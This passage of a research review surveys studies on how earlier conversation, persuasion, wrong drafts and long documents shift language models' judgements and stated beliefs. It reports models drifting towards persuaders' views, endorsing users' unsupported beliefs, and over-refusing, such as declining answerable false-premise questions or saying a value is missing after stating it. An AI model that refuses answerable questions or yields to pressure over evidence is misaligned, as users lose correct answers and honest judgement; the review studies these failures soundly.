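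In a control experiment, Temkit replaced fifty evenly split verdicts with fifty trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano's score moved from −0.30 to −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, and Llama 3.2 3B's moved from −0.45 to −0.18. By the score's definition, fifty irrelevant exchanges made Llama 18 points more likely to approve a piece of code. That would be a lean towards yes without a one-sided history, as saturation drift requires, but it appears after fifty short exchanges rather than in a nearly full window. Most of the shift still came from the earlier judgements.

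The preprint's remedy is to give each item a fresh context, so that the model can't follow or react against earlier verdicts. This takes more computation because the system can't reuse its processing of a shared conversation. Temkit therefore recommends it mainly for consequential decisions and items on which the model is uncertain, and suggests shuffling and balancing the remaining batches.

Balancing the history is a weaker fix, since evenly split histories still shifted answers by about 10 points in the main experiment. When three models judged all 21 items in one conversation, with good and bad items interleaved, their answers showed no significant trend from early to late positions but still differed from those they gave in fresh contexts. Sorting the items from best to worst produced a steep rise in "no" answers, but the worst items came last, so the rise is weak evidence about the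 effect of history.

### Debate, persuasion and long reading

In the preprint *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied richer material than verdicts or filler. They asked a model a question, gave it a conversation or a long text, and then asked the question again. They measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements, and behaviour by giving it a task in which each available action implied a position, such as choosing a vegan restaurant.

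The conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that a model might refuse as harmful. The researchers paired models from different developers and ran each pair three times. In debates, each model argued one side and tried to convince the other model. In the persuasion test, only one model tried to persuade the other, over ten rounds, using a set technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.

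For the reading test, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. In a variant, the model worked as a research agent and searched for material itself. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying facts.

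| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The figures for conversations are high partly because the researchers picked safety queries that one model accepted and the other refused, so every pair began with a disagreement. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed without a conversation. Asking each question twice with nothing in between would measure that background rate.

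Not every change is an error. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a model that changes its mind after hearing a good argument may be reasoning well. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety queries and persuaded the other model that the request was harmful. In those cases, the other model's response was confirmatory because it endorsed a claim from the conversation, but the model also became more cautious.

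Behaviour changed too, though not always by the same amount as stated beliefs. After debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4's changed in 40.0%, considerably more often than its beliefs did. In the research setting, only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs changed but 9.9% of its actions did, so a check that relied on asking the model for its opinion would miss most of the change in behaviour.

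Geng and colleagues then varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early and then stabilised, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew. Each round added both persuasion and text, so either could have caused the continued change in behaviour.

The reading test used excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts from two conservative texts generally changed more answers, while changes from two progressive texts usually appeared early or not at all. The models' starting positions may explain some of this contrast. Most gave mainly progressive answers at first (GPT-5 chose the conservative option on about 22% of questions), so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. The researchers chose these four texts because they had already produced observable changes, so the results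 may overstate how much length matters for a typical book.

An 80,000-token excerpt contains more argument than a 5,000-token one, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the texts were responsible. They used semantic similarity to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question. They then either masked those sentences and left the rest of the text in place, or gave the model only those sentences.

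Masking had no consistent effect. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed between 83.3% and 90.0% of its answers on the ten questions in this test, however many sentences were masked. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific statements about the topic. That may be right, but even 200 sentences are a small part of a book, so much of the argument could remain without them.

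In the other condition, ten relevant sentences from a conservative text were enough to change 76.7% of Grok 4's answers, and fifty changed 90.0%. A few paragraphs had almost the same effect as the long text, so the long text's influence probably didn't depend on how much of the context window it occupied. DeepSeek V3.1 changed far fewer answers in every condition, generally between 7% and 17% with the conservative texts. Each condition had about 30 combinations of text and question, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

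All these texts were in the models' context windows. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a popular summary of the research, opens by saying that Grok 4 had been "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy and attributes the result to a change in training data. This is wrong, and the same article later says that the drift occurred without any update to the model's parameters. Training would have changed Grok 4's answers in every later conversation, whereas text in the context affects only the conversation that contains it, unless a memory feature carries it over.

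### Wrong drafts left in the context

In *Contextual Drag*, a Princeton preprint, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used mathematical problems to measure how a failed attempt in its context affects a model. Unlike most political and moral questions, these problems have answers that a researcher can mark right or wrong. This situation is common because many systems ask a model to review and improve an earlier draft.

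The researchers tested 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems first with nothing else in the context, and then with one or two incorrect drafts and explicit instructions to check them before answering. The drafts came from the strongest of the openly available models, so their errors were plausible. The test included only problems that these models solved some of the time.

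Accuracy typically fell by 10–20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell much further, from 51.9% to 17.5%, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it had one wrong draft. On the Game of 24, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two. The leading commercial models lost less accuracy. With one draft, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the 2024 competition problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on those from 2025. These two sets contained only 10 and 13 problems, so small differences between their results mean little.

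Length is probably not the cause, because correct drafts also lengthen the context and they generally improved performance. Results on the Game of 24 show more directly that models carried over some of a wrong draft's structure, even when they did not copy its result. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the arithmetic operations at the branches, and counted the edits needed to turn a new answer's tree into the wrong draft's. Answers that models gave after seeing the draft needed fewer edits than answers they gave without it.

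Even when models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy still fell substantially on every type of task except general knowledge, and their answers to the Game of 24 still resembled the faulty draft. In the subset of cases where a model had worked out for itself that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their lost accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level.

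This result makes a confirmatory response harder to define. When a model rejects a draft and then makes a similar mistake, the draft has still shaped its conclusion, but a study that counted only explicit agreement would record the response as independent. This behavior also differs from sycophancy, because the prompt described the draft as wrong and a sycophantic model would have avoided following it.

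The effect can build up over repeated attempts. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it kept revising its own answer, but taking the most common answer from several independent attempts steadily improved accuracy. As with Temkit's test items, the model did better when it started fresh each time. Cheng and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite or filter the draft first, and training it to start afresh after rejecting a draft. Both helped, but neither fully restored the accuracy the model had without a draft.

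### A single turn, and repeated reminders

In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a preprint from August, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) separated the effect of bias in a user's message from the effect of having an earlier user turn at all. They gave eight models the same decision with no earlier user turn, with a neutral one and with a biased one. The nine biases they tested are known from human psychology and include anchoring on an initial number and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take).

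The score measures how much a model's numerical answer changes between a neutral and a slanted version of each scenario, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, was 0.350 with no earlier turn, 0.436 after a neutral turn and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a neutral turn therefore raised the average by 0.086, and replacing it with a biased turn lowered the average by 0.035.

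A neutral turn raised the score in seven of the eight models, by 0.019 to 0.086. Replacing it with a biased turn significantly lowered the score in five. The researchers suggest that the models learned in training to be cautious when a bias is obvious. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the reverse pattern. Its score fell by 0.101 after a neutral turn and rose by 0.037 when the turn was biased.

A user's particular bias did not pass to the model. For instance, the model was no more likely to show confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports one's existing view, after a user who showed it than after a user who showed a different bias. Confirmation bias, the closest of the nine biases to what saturation drift describes, barely changed with the presence or content of the earlier turn.

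The presence effect may also have another explanation, because Weerasekara and colleagues ignore the sign when they calculate the scores. Answers that become more erratic in both directions therefore raise the average as much as answers that become more biased in one. The design adds only a single turn, so it can't show how an effect develops over a long conversation. It does show that comparing a biased conversation with an empty context can mislead, because part of the difference may come from having any conversation at all.

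*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study that Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, examined longer conversations. They created nine artificial users to test whether a model would endorse unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding (an intervention repeated during the conversation), one with a single safety instruction that set the model's persona, and one with no intervention. Two GPT models, which did not see the intervention prompts, then scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the assistant confirmed the user's main belief.

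Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Its score differed from that of the single instruction by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of periodic grounding to 0.18 against it. If the influence of an opening instruction faded quickly as a conversation grew, repeated grounding should have had a clearer advantage over 12 turns than it did. The result may not hold over hundreds of turns.

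Liu and colleagues scored each conversation as a whole, so the results don't show whether endorsement rose from turn to turn. The judges may also have been able to tell which version they were reading, since a simple classifier identified the version from the assistant's replies 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The results are consistent with the benefit from reminders that Dongre and colleagues found when testing their equilibrium model, but nine artificial users are too few to establish how large that benefit is in practice.

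### Where the results agree and clash

The strongest common finding is that content matters more than length. In Prasad's experiment, changing the type of filler had a larger effect than filling the window. In *AMEL*, fifty earlier verdicts moved answers much more than fifty trivia questions. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, wrong drafts lowered accuracy while correct ones raised it. The comparisons use different models and measures, so they are less likely to share a flaw.

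The results on length look contradictory. Prasad found a rise in some models, *AMEL* found almost none in most tests, and Geng and colleagues found growth in behaviour and with some texts but not others. This may be partly because the comparisons start at different lengths. Prasad compared an empty context with a full one, so the difference includes the effect of having any history at all. The shortest history in *AMEL* already had five turns. If a model shifts after the first few turns and then stops changing, Prasad's comparison would show an effect of length and the one in *AMEL* would not. Measurements at many points between one turn and a full window would test this explanation.

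The studies disagree more sharply about direction. The models in Geng and colleagues' experiments moved towards the views in the texts they read. However, a biased user turn often made models less biased than a neutral one did, and by *AMEL*'s own definition, models answered yes most often after a run of noes. This may be because the earlier conversation related to the final question in different ways. Geng and colleagues' models read arguments relevant to the question they then had to answer. In *AMEL*, the earlier verdicts were about other pieces of code or other meals, which gave models a standard of comparison but no evidence about the item they were judging. A model could follow the evidence in the first case, and in the second judge an item more favourably because the earlier ones had set a low standard.

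Larger models were more stable in most of the tests with a correct answer, including Prasad's false claims and Cheng and colleagues' mathematics. But in debates, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs far more than GPT-OSS-120B did, and AIhub claims that more capable models often drift more. A stronger model may be better at both spotting false claims and following long arguments, which would make it steadier on facts but easier to sway on questions of value.

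None of these studies separates sensitivity from response bias. The claims in Prasad's study were all false, and most of Geng and colleagues' questions had no right answer, so H and F can't be calculated for them. *AMEL* comes closest, because it includes 21 items whose correct answer is clearly yes and 21 whose correct answer is clearly no. Its published responses could be used to calculate d' and c after 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns.

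## Experiments on claims about long documents

The conversations in the experiments above contained verdicts, arguments or opinions that a model could copy. A contract or an annual report usually contains none of these about the claim being tested, so it better isolates the effect of length. If the researcher also invents the facts in the document, every question about it has a known right answer.

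### An invented world

In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) presents VeyraBench, a test built around the Book of Veyra, a synthetic reference work that describes 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated every name and number from fixed tables, without a language model, so no model can have learned the facts in training. Many entries share values, such as the name of a discoverer, which makes them easy to confuse. The scored questions cover only facts that would be very hard to guess.

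Eliav cut the book to six nominal lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens and produced each in four formats: plain text, prose, tables and markdown (a simple markup language). The nominal lengths match the token counts of the table versions. Plain text takes about 27% fewer tokens than tables, so the longest plain-text version has 374,446.

At each length, a model answered 20 questions of each of three types, three times in every format:

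- Recall questions ask for a stated fact, such as the name of a system's star.
- False-premise questions state a wrong value and ask the model to confirm it. One example is "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?", when the book gives 412 thousand.
- Absent-fact questions ask for something that the book never states about an entity.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, were tested only up to 128,000 tokens because their context windows are smaller.

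Each length has its own questions, so a few unusually hard questions at one length could look like an effect of length. Eliav therefore took 20 anchor questions from the shortest version and repeated them at every longer one. These anchor questions revealed at least one false trend. Gemini's recall from markdown appeared to improve from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but its answers to the anchor questions were almost perfect at both lengths.

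However, the anchor questions don't control for position. Each longer version begins with the shorter ones, so the anchor facts always lie within about the first 2,000 tokens and are further from the question in longer versions.

### Refusals rose and agreement did not

The models agreed with a false premise 19 times in the whole dataset. They gave 5,760 answers to false premises in the main questions, so the overall rate was at most 0.3%. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3% (5 of 60 answers), from Qwen 35B with 128,000 tokens of markdown. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 absent-fact probes.

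Refusals changed far more. The table shows the percentage of false-premise questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | 2k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | not tested | not tested |
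| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | not tested | not tested |

Eliav attributes the rise to each model approaching its own limit. This fits the two Claude models fairly well. Haiku refused most questions at a nominal 128,000 tokens, which is 64% of its window, and Sonnet did so at a nominal 512,000, about half of its window. But Gemini, whose window is as large as Sonnet's, refused only 25% at 512,000 tokens, and Qwen 35B refused 15.4% with its window about 71% full. Differences in training or design must matter as well.

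Failure to find the facts does not fully explain the refusals either. At 64,000 tokens every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly, yet Haiku refused 70.4% of the false-premise questions. At 128,000 tokens its recall averaged 73% across the four formats, and it refused almost 90% of the false-premise questions. Perhaps the model searches the document for the figure stated in the question, does not find it, and reports that the information is missing instead of giving the correct figure. Eliav suggests that training which penalises confident errors may have made abstention the safer response, and proposes comparing a model before and after such training.

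The preprint reports 30,480 answers in total, but its counts for individual models add up to no more than 27,600. It gives 5,520 for each model that completed all six lengths and fewer for the other three. The counts for the main questions do add up, so the discrepancy is probably in the counts for the anchor questions.

### What the low agreement rate covers

A wrong figure alone puts little pressure on a model when the question gives no reason to believe it and ends by inviting a check. A manager who writes that she has already told her board that a supplier can raise its prices puts more pressure on the model, because she has committed herself to the claim and may object to a correction. VeyraBench includes no such user and no earlier conversation. In Prasad's experiment, the content of the earlier conversation had a larger effect than length. In VeyraBench, a long document alone rarely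 led these five models to endorse an unsupported number.

The refusals also leave less evidence about agreement. Haiku refused about 215 of its 240 false-premise questions at 128,000 tokens, which leaves about 25 answers. Even if none of those agreed with the premise, the true rate of agreement among answered questions could be as high as 11% (the upper 95% limit). That limit would be higher if the three repetitions of a question tend to produce the same answer.

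The absence of fabrication has a similar weakness. Declining is the correct response to an absent-fact question, so a model that declined every question would score perfectly. The result is more convincing for Gemini at 64,000 tokens, because it answered nearly all the recall questions and refused almost no false premises, so it was distinguishing missing facts from stated ones.

VeyraBench also has no questions that state the correct value and ask for confirmation, so its results can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

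### Instructions that make models over-cautious

Developers often tell models not to invent anything, but this instruction can cause refusals. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured this effect with four models. They inserted invented facts at ten positions in text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, using ten text lengths up to each model's limit, and asked 30 questions about each version. The questions covered stated facts, inferences, and information the text did not contain.

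The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the text. The stricter prompt also told it to say when something was not mentioned, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the percentage of correct responses at each model's maximum length, under the standard prompt and then the stricter one. For absent facts, the correct response is to recognise that the information is missing.

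| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |

Only GPT-5 mini became much more cautious. It seems to have changed its threshold for answering without getting better at telling stated facts from absent ones. If a correct answer about a stated fact counts as a hit and an invented answer about an absent one counts as a false alarm, d' is 1.84 under the standard prompt and 1.86 under the stricter one. The value of c, which here measures willingness to answer, moves from −0.31 to +0.35. This calculation is rough because the questions were not yes-or-no and a wrong answer about a stated fact counts as a miss.

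Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that a model can score well on absent facts by refusing questions indiscriminately. Their results also suggest that the perfect fabrication scores on VeyraBench may not generalize to other texts. Haiku failed 22–23% of the absent-fact questions about Balzac under either prompt, but none in the Book of Veyra. A missing entry in a regular list of attributes is probably easier to notice than a missing detail in a novel, where a plausible guess is easy to make.

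In another test, the researchers scattered ten facts through a full context. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions about stated facts when most of the facts were near the edges, and none when they were clustered in the centre. The reported p-value of about 0.00001 was calculated as if the ten answers were independent. But in each condition the model gave all ten in a single response, so one refusal could have produced all ten failures.

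### Unused evidence, failed inference and a biased answer

A model can answer a yes-or-no question wrongly because it did not use the relevant premises, because it used them but failed to combine them, or because it leans towards one of the two answers. Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), distinguishes these causes with a method called matched-prior subtraction. It has three steps:

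1. Give the model the premises, the distractors and the question, and measure how strongly it favours yes over no.
2. Repeat the measurement with a control prompt that has the same distractors, format and length but lacks the content of the premises. This shows which way the model leans without the evidence.
3. Subtract the second measurement from the first. What remains is the influence of the evidence.

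The invented scores below illustrate how the subtraction helps. A positive score means the model answers yes. The correct answer in every row is no.

| Cause of the error | Full prompt | Control prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises not used | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Premises combined wrongly | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Lean towards yes | +0.5 | +2.5 | −2.0 |

All three models wrongly answer yes. In the last row, the evidence moved the model far towards no, but not far enough to overcome its initial bias towards yes. Requiring a score above 2.5 for a yes would correct this answer without changing the model's reasoning.

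Sainath applied the method to open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 families. When irrelevant text surrounded the premises, the evidence had almost no influence on the decision in the early layers, but its influence rose sharply in the late ones.

Other tests used synthetic problems with several premises. One inference rule tested was modus tollens, which infers "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Many failures came from a biased threshold. Adjusting it raised accuracy to 83–93% on several rules in the "oracle" condition. "Oracle" usually means that the model receives the relevant premises directly.

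The adjustment a model needed depended on whether the evidence came at the front, in the middle, at the end or in scattered pieces. A threshold that suits one arrangement could therefore cause errors in another. In a test of saturation drift, a change in the evidence's position could also look like an effect of length on the model's lean.

Separating context saturation drift from context compression bias requires testing many combinations of conditions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests every combination of four lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, ten positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning. It uses five versions of each combination, for a total of 3,200 samples.

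### Length without distraction

Even when a model can find all the evidence, a longer input can make it less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, and placed up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. The problems covered arithmetic, school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. In a separate test, the models had to recite the evidence and the question exactly, and any deviation counted as a failure.

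At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as in the short version, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On sums of three variables, about 7,000 tokens were enough to reduce its accuracy by 59 percentage points from a 96% baseline, while exact recitation fell by only 8 points.

Du and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally helped, but Llama and Mistral, the two open models in the study, still lost at least 7 points on every task with 30,000 spaces. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when they put the evidence directly before the question. When they blocked all attention to the filler, leaving only the evidence and the question, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task.

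Attention dilution can't explain that last result, because blocked tokens receive no weight. The main remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. The researchers connect the loss to positional biases that models learn in training.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o answered every variable sum correctly and lost 7 points on school mathematics, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points. The figures for Claude are less reliable because two of its four rows in the results are identical. Its reported accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. If that figure is right, many of its responses were probably refusals or in a form the scoring could not read.

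An example in the paper resembles the refusals in VeyraBench. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly writes that the variable x2 equals 100, but then writes that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot solve the problem.

Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra step, since accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no padding. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-context benchmark.

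The remedy depends on the model reciting the right passages. On RULER, open models failed to retrieve the right evidence and did worse with this method than without it. A model asked for passages relevant to a claim might also recite those that support it and omit the exception. Recitation in effect compresses the document, so it can introduce the same bias. Bansal and colleagues instead keep the full text and briefly train the model on it, which they found a better use of computation than having the model write more reasoning.

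### Where the evidence sits in a full window

Results from experiments on fuller windows differ from what the theories of position in the second section suggested, which was that an opening remark might keep its influence while a contract moves into the middle of the window, where text has less influence. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The experiments placed short passages at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

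Until the context window was about half full, the models used information at either end better than information in the middle. Beyond that point, accuracy for information at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy stayed higher for information at the end. At full length, Llama 3 70B did best with evidence at the end and worst with evidence at the beginning.

The pattern followed the share of the window filled, even though half a window is 4,000 tokens for the smallest models in the study and 64,000 for the largest. This suggests that fullness affects position bias separately from the token count. If the same holds for opinions, the manager's opening remark would lose its advantage over the contract in a nearly full window, and her most recent message would gain influence. But Veseli and colleagues measured how accurately models used facts, not how far they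 followed a user's view.

Each passage came with a retrieval question, which one sentence answers directly, and a reasoning question, which requires combining sentences. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, its reasoning accuracy was higher and depended much less on position. For Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning accuracy was 82% after a correct retrieval answer and 38% after a wrong one.

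Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026) confirm in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* that position biases persist in modern models, though the effects don't appear on every task. In the tests on Balzac, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on inferences fell to almost 50% for facts in the middle, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a similar split on computer code in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The leading models could reproduce code word for word from any position, but their understanding of what it did deteriorated severely when it was in the middle of a long context.

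### From Chroma's tests to newer models

In a July 2025 report, Chroma tested earlier models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept a question and its answer the same while varying the length of the irrelevant text and the answer's position within it, using eight lengths and eleven positions. Performance declined faster with length when the question and the relevant sentence were less similar in meaning. Position made no notable difference, perhaps because the task required finding only one sentence. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long contexts, but it released its code so that others could repeat the tests.

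The models also failed in different ways. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and distractors mentioned advice from a professor or advice the narrator no longer believed. When uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Such an answer is confirmatory when it repeats a claim from a distractor.

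Simple retrieval has since improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered between 93% and 100% of VeyraBench's recall questions at 512,000 tokens, depending on the format. Sonnet 5 correctly answered 67% to 87%, and three-quarters of its wrong answers on the markdown version were refusals.

Reasoning remains harder. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models on logic problems written as computer code, and all eight fell to chance as the deductions grew longer. The number of steps and the length of the text increased together, reaching 22 steps and 62,000 tokens in the hardest problems, so the result can't be attributed to length alone.

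Models can also fail on much shorter texts when the irrelevant parts look like the relevant ones. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) tests whether models can find the evidence for a contradiction in simplified English text whose sentences all resemble each other. Performance was already collapsing at 128 sentences, or roughly 1,600 tokens. Checking a claim against a contract is a similar task, because the clause that contradicts the claim may look much like the others.

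### Whether errors lean towards accepting claims

Most of these experiments report only accuracy, but Veseli and colleagues' results hint at a bias. Their questions had equal numbers of true and false answers, so a model that guessed after failing to retrieve the evidence should have been right half the time. But after a wrong retrieval answer, four of the six models answered only 35–42% of the reasoning questions correctly.

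A consistent bias towards one answer could explain this. The two questions about a passage have the same correct answer, so a model biased towards yes will tend to get both wrong when the answer is no, and a model biased towards no will tend to get both wrong when it is yes. A model that declined to answer both questions would also get both wrong. Counting the yes answers at each length would distinguish these possibilities.

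*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark of claims about recently published novels. People who had read the novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. The model receives the whole book and judges each claim separately, and it earns credit only if it gets both claims in a pair right. Answering "true" every time therefore scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o had the highest score in the original tests, at 55.8%, and no open model did better than chance.

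That score leaves 44.2% of pairs with at least one error. A model accepts a false claim when it calls both claims in a pair true, and rejects a true claim when it calls both false. Saturation drift should make the first error more common relative to the second as the books get longer.

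## Experiments on retrieved passages that compete or disagree

A web search often returns passages that contradict each other. A model that answers from them could follow the majority, favour the passage that matches the answer it would have given without them, or lean towards the answer that the question's wording seems to suggest. Adding more passages might strengthen any of these tendencies.

### Passages that match the prior belief

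In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2. They asked each model questions without giving it any documents and had it write a passage supporting each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer, for example that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage, so the remaining prior beliefs were fairly firm.

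The models then read two to four passages and chose their prior answer, the alternative or "Uncertain". The table shows the percentage of times they kept their prior answer, excluding "Uncertain" responses, on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. "1 of 3" means one of three passages supported the prior answer.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
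| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 75.7 | 87.7 | 99.1 |

The models generally gave the answer that more passages supported, and they nearly always gave up their prior answer when no passage supported it. But GPT-4 and Vicuna 33B still kept their prior answer about half the time when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones by two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

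They also report that the bias grew with the amount of evidence, even when the two sides stayed balanced. Between "1 of 2" and "2 of 4", the share rose in seven of the eight models, which resembles saturation drift. However, the larger sets also included Wikipedia text that supported the correct answer, so when a model's prior belief was correct, its side gained a genuine passage while the other side gained an invented one. The effect was less general on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. There, the share changed by less than two percentage points in five of the eight models.

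Authorship could explain some of the preference too. Each model wrote its own supporting passage, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages for every model. Only ChatGPT therefore received two passages by the same writer in the "1 of 2" test, and it did not favor its prior belief, keeping it 43.0% of the time on PopQA and 50.0% on StrategyQA.

### When keeping a belief is justified

A model can keep its prior answer without being biased. Suppose a model is 80% confident, based on its training, that a company has its head office in Leeds. A search returns two equally reliable passages, one supporting Leeds and one supporting Hull. They cancel out, so the model should still answer Leeds.

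Suppose the passage for Hull comes from the official company register and would be 20 times as probable if Hull were correct. The passage for Leeds is an old blog post that would be only twice as probable if Leeds were correct. The final odds for Leeds are 4 × 2/20 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%, so the model should switch to Hull. The model shows confirmation bias if it stays with Leeds because it gives the register less weight for disagreeing with what it already believed.

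Compared with a Bayesian reasoner, GPT-4 does not show bias in the balanced test on PopQA. With equally strong passages on both sides, a Bayesian reasoner would always keep its prior answer, whereas GPT-4 did so 65.4% of the time. To show bias, an experiment would need to use passages of known strength and swap which ones supported the prior belief.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examines whether models' confidence follows the quality of the evidence. Incomplete but accurate evidence raised confidence slightly, as it should. When the evidence was unreliable, the models' confidence did not properly reflect that. Irrelevant evidence should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence on all but one of the measures. This last error makes a model more hesitant, not more agreeable, and resembles the refusals that increased with document length in VeyraBench.

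### The wording of the question

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studies which features of a passage lead a model to adopt its answer. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, combines disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with web passages on both sides. The version for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant, read pairs of passages, one supporting yes and one supporting no, in both orders, and were told to use only the supplied text. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

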